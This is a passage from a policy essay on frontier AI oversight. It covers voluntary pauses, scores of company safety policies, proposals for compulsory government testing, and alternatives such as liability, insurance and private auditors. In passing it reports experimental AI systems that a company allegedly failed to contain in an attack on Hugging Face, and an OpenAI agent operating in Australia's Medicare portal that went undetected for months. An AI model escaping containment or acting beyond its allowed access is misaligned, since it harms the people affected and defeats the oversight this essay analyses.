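No regulator ordered these pauses, though California's law can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework. But several of OpenAI's changes followed the attack on Hugging Face, so they mainly show how the company behaves after a serious, widely known accident. Outsiders also hear mostly about the pauses that companies choose to announce, and may never learn when managers considered a pause and decided against it.

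On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own pauses when they called for stricter rules, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). They evidently don't think voluntary pauses are enough.

The companies' promises have been less reliable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its February 2026 policy it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one overtake it, but the same argument supports a rule that binds both. Anthropic still paused some work that summer. The weaker pledge mainly makes it harder for outsiders to predict when the company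 will stop.

In the White House accord of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI each promised to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, agree on an easy test and still keep its promise.

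### What companies' policies commit them to

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions about them. The assessors explained each score and supported it with quotations from the policy.

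Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by copying their competitors. The gap was widest in governance, where a company that combined the best practices would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

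Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development and left it unclear who could make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to competitors. If each company only has to be as careful as the others, standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a policy.

These scores measure what companies' documents say, so a company that protects its models well can score low if it describes the protection badly. The scoring also involved judgement, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite in February. Still, outsiders can hold a company only to commitments it has made, and most of these companies had made few firm ones.

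### Who wants which rule

OpenAI moved towards compulsory rules during 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models, with the developer keeping the final decision. Two days later, in early June, Altman urged Congress to fund government testing but reject a system of approvals, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026).

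By September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer was arguing that voluntary commitments were no longer enough because frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). But he still referred Congress to the June plan, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would accept a government veto.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if a model fails its tests. Anthropic's draft law is more cautious and would require a judge's agreement.

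President Trump says he sees "tremendous self-policing" in the industry, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Leading the Future, a political group, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave the group $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together with their firm, gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity.

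Some members of both parties in Congress support compulsory testing. In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed testing by the Energy Department. Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports.

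AP also quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works. She supports mandatory audits for every frontier developer because models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

Security companies responded to Britain's October plans with different priorities. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation", while Richard Wainwright of Okta wanted the government to consider kill switches, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

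| Position | Who should test | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | The company and its chosen auditor, with voluntary government testing | The company |
| OpenAI's June plan | A federal civilian agency, with certified private assessors making periodic checks | The company, which must publish the findings and its response |
| Amodei's essay | A government agency or authorised private organisations | The government can block or reverse a release |
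| Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department | The company can't release the model unless it takes part in the testing programme |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | The NSA | The company must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations first |

### Objections to compulsory review

Governments may lack the staff and technical skill to assess models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 model assessments before the June executive order but had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. A government that disliked the requirement could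 weaken it by underfunding CAISI.

More money would help CAISI, and a House draft would authorise $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If 11 models a year needed a full review, as in the earlier example of two-stage screening, that budget would provide about $9 million for each, though CAISI also has other work. Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. OpenAI suggests competitive pay and temporary government postings for experienced researchers. Many of them would presumably come from the companies under review, so the agency would need its own rules on conflicts of interest.

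Until the agency has enough staff, a late review could hold back open-weight releases but let a developer offer a hosted model to a small group.

Political interference is a more serious concern. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, and White House officials had reportedly been concerned about his ties to the company. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". An administration in a dispute with Anthropic might be tempted to find fault with the company's next model.

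Amodei wants the government to have the power anyway, but only for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those risks. He also wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal would provide some of that protection. A voluntary system may be no less political, since officials can still pressure a company in private.

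Reviews could also be too slow for a field that changes every few months. A deadline limits the delay, but a short one may not leave time to finish the longest tests unless the agency starts them during training.

Critics also suspect that large firms want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Stanciuc noted that a well-resourced laboratory already performs every duty OpenAI wanted Congress to impose, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, made a similar point to Fortune about costs for independent developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would draw accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance.

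Even if the accusation is true, a self-interested company can still support a good rule. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with Brockman's donation, since an executive who expected strict rules to protect his company would have little reason to fund a group that opposes them. Lehane wants the duties to apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable models. That would spare most startups, but a small company that built a model as dangerous as Astra should still have to test it. The government could help pay for the test instead of exempting the company.

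Foreign developers are harder to deal with. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, warns that regulation could make America fall behind China, though she is objecting to different laws in fifty states and supports a federal framework. A two-month test before each release would delay every American model by two months, but the delays would not accumulate if the developer could keep working on the next model during the test. Requiring a test before internal use could slow development more, because companies now use their models to help build the next ones.

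A country can require tests for any model sold within its borders. OpenAI wants US federal agencies to refuse frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Neither measure stops a criminal from downloading a foreign model. A national rule can therefore reduce the danger from the companies it covers, but protection against models from other companies depends on better defences and agreements with other countries.

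Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether a review is fair. The thresholds for covered models under Trump's June order are classified, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Stanciuc reports that only established companies have read the review rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, argues that a civilian agency should do the testing in mostly unclassified ways so that it doesn't become a licensing system.

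Test tasks and working exploits have to stay secret, but the agency could publish its criteria, general testing method and decision. It could also give the developer the full evidence and let a court see it if the developer appealed. The public would then know more than it does when a company decides privately.

### What could replace a test

**Liability after harm** would make developers pay for more of the damage their models cause, which would give them a stronger reason to test. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to pay for the full $1 billion of harm would choose to spend $300 million on waiting. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a startup worth $1 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, the expected harm is $500 million, but the startup's expected loss is at most $10 million.

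Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used, and compensation can't bring back people who have died. Lawsuits take time as well. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

OpenAI's blueprint opposes a blanket exemption from liability, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint doesn't turn this principle into a workable standard. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants both liability rules and government power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. These measures work well together because a court could treat a skipped test as evidence of negligence.

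Insurance could make some developers test before release, since an insurer can demand an audit before it offers cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to government to have explicit cover for those risks. But insurers have little data on past AI disasters to help them set prices. And if a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer has no financial stake in the other $49.5 billion of a $50 billion disaster. Insurance therefore works better for moderate losses than for the catastrophes that justify the strictest tests.

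Published results let customers and outside researchers challenge a developer's claims. They may be enough for a model that screening shows to be well below the dangerous level. But they can't replace an independent test for the highest-risk class, because outsiders can't check the most sensitive evidence and a developer may leave out an unfavourable result. Brundage and colleagues argue that much of this information should stay confidential and that experts need to interpret it.

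Monitoring after release catches some dangers that tests miss, but the harm may occur before anyone detects it. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that it took months to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal. He argued that compulsory incident reporting would have little effect unless companies could also see what their agents were doing in real time. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor every copy.

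### Private auditors or government reviewers

Of these alternatives, only a private audit could include the same test that a government would run. Requiring outside audits also has unusually broad support. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed compulsory third-party reviews. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, says that both large developers and safety advocates favour outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

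Proposals differ on whether private auditors can replace government reviewers. Gottheimer thinks they can't, because they have limited capacity and lack security clearances, though MeriTalk reports that he considers them useful to developers. OpenAI also wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state can fully replicate its expertise and access. Brundage and colleagues favour a network of private auditors, partly so that safety does not depend entirely on the government's expertise, capacity and speed. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch.

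Security clearances matter most in tests for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where testers may need classified information to recognise a dangerous answer. They matter less for many cyber tests, which private companies such as Irregular already run. Governments can clear private staff, but the current lack of clearances is a good reason not to rely on private auditors alone for weapons tests.

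A private auditor's main weakness is that the company under review usually pays it and may choose another next time. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want an oversight body that can revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. A regulator could go further by assigning the auditor and paying it from a fee on all frontier developers.

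With those protections, private auditors could do much of the cyber testing, and government specialists could run the tests that require classified knowledge. A public authority should still decide whether a failed test stops a release, because the decision puts people outside the company at risk, and they have no say in whom the company or its auditor employs.
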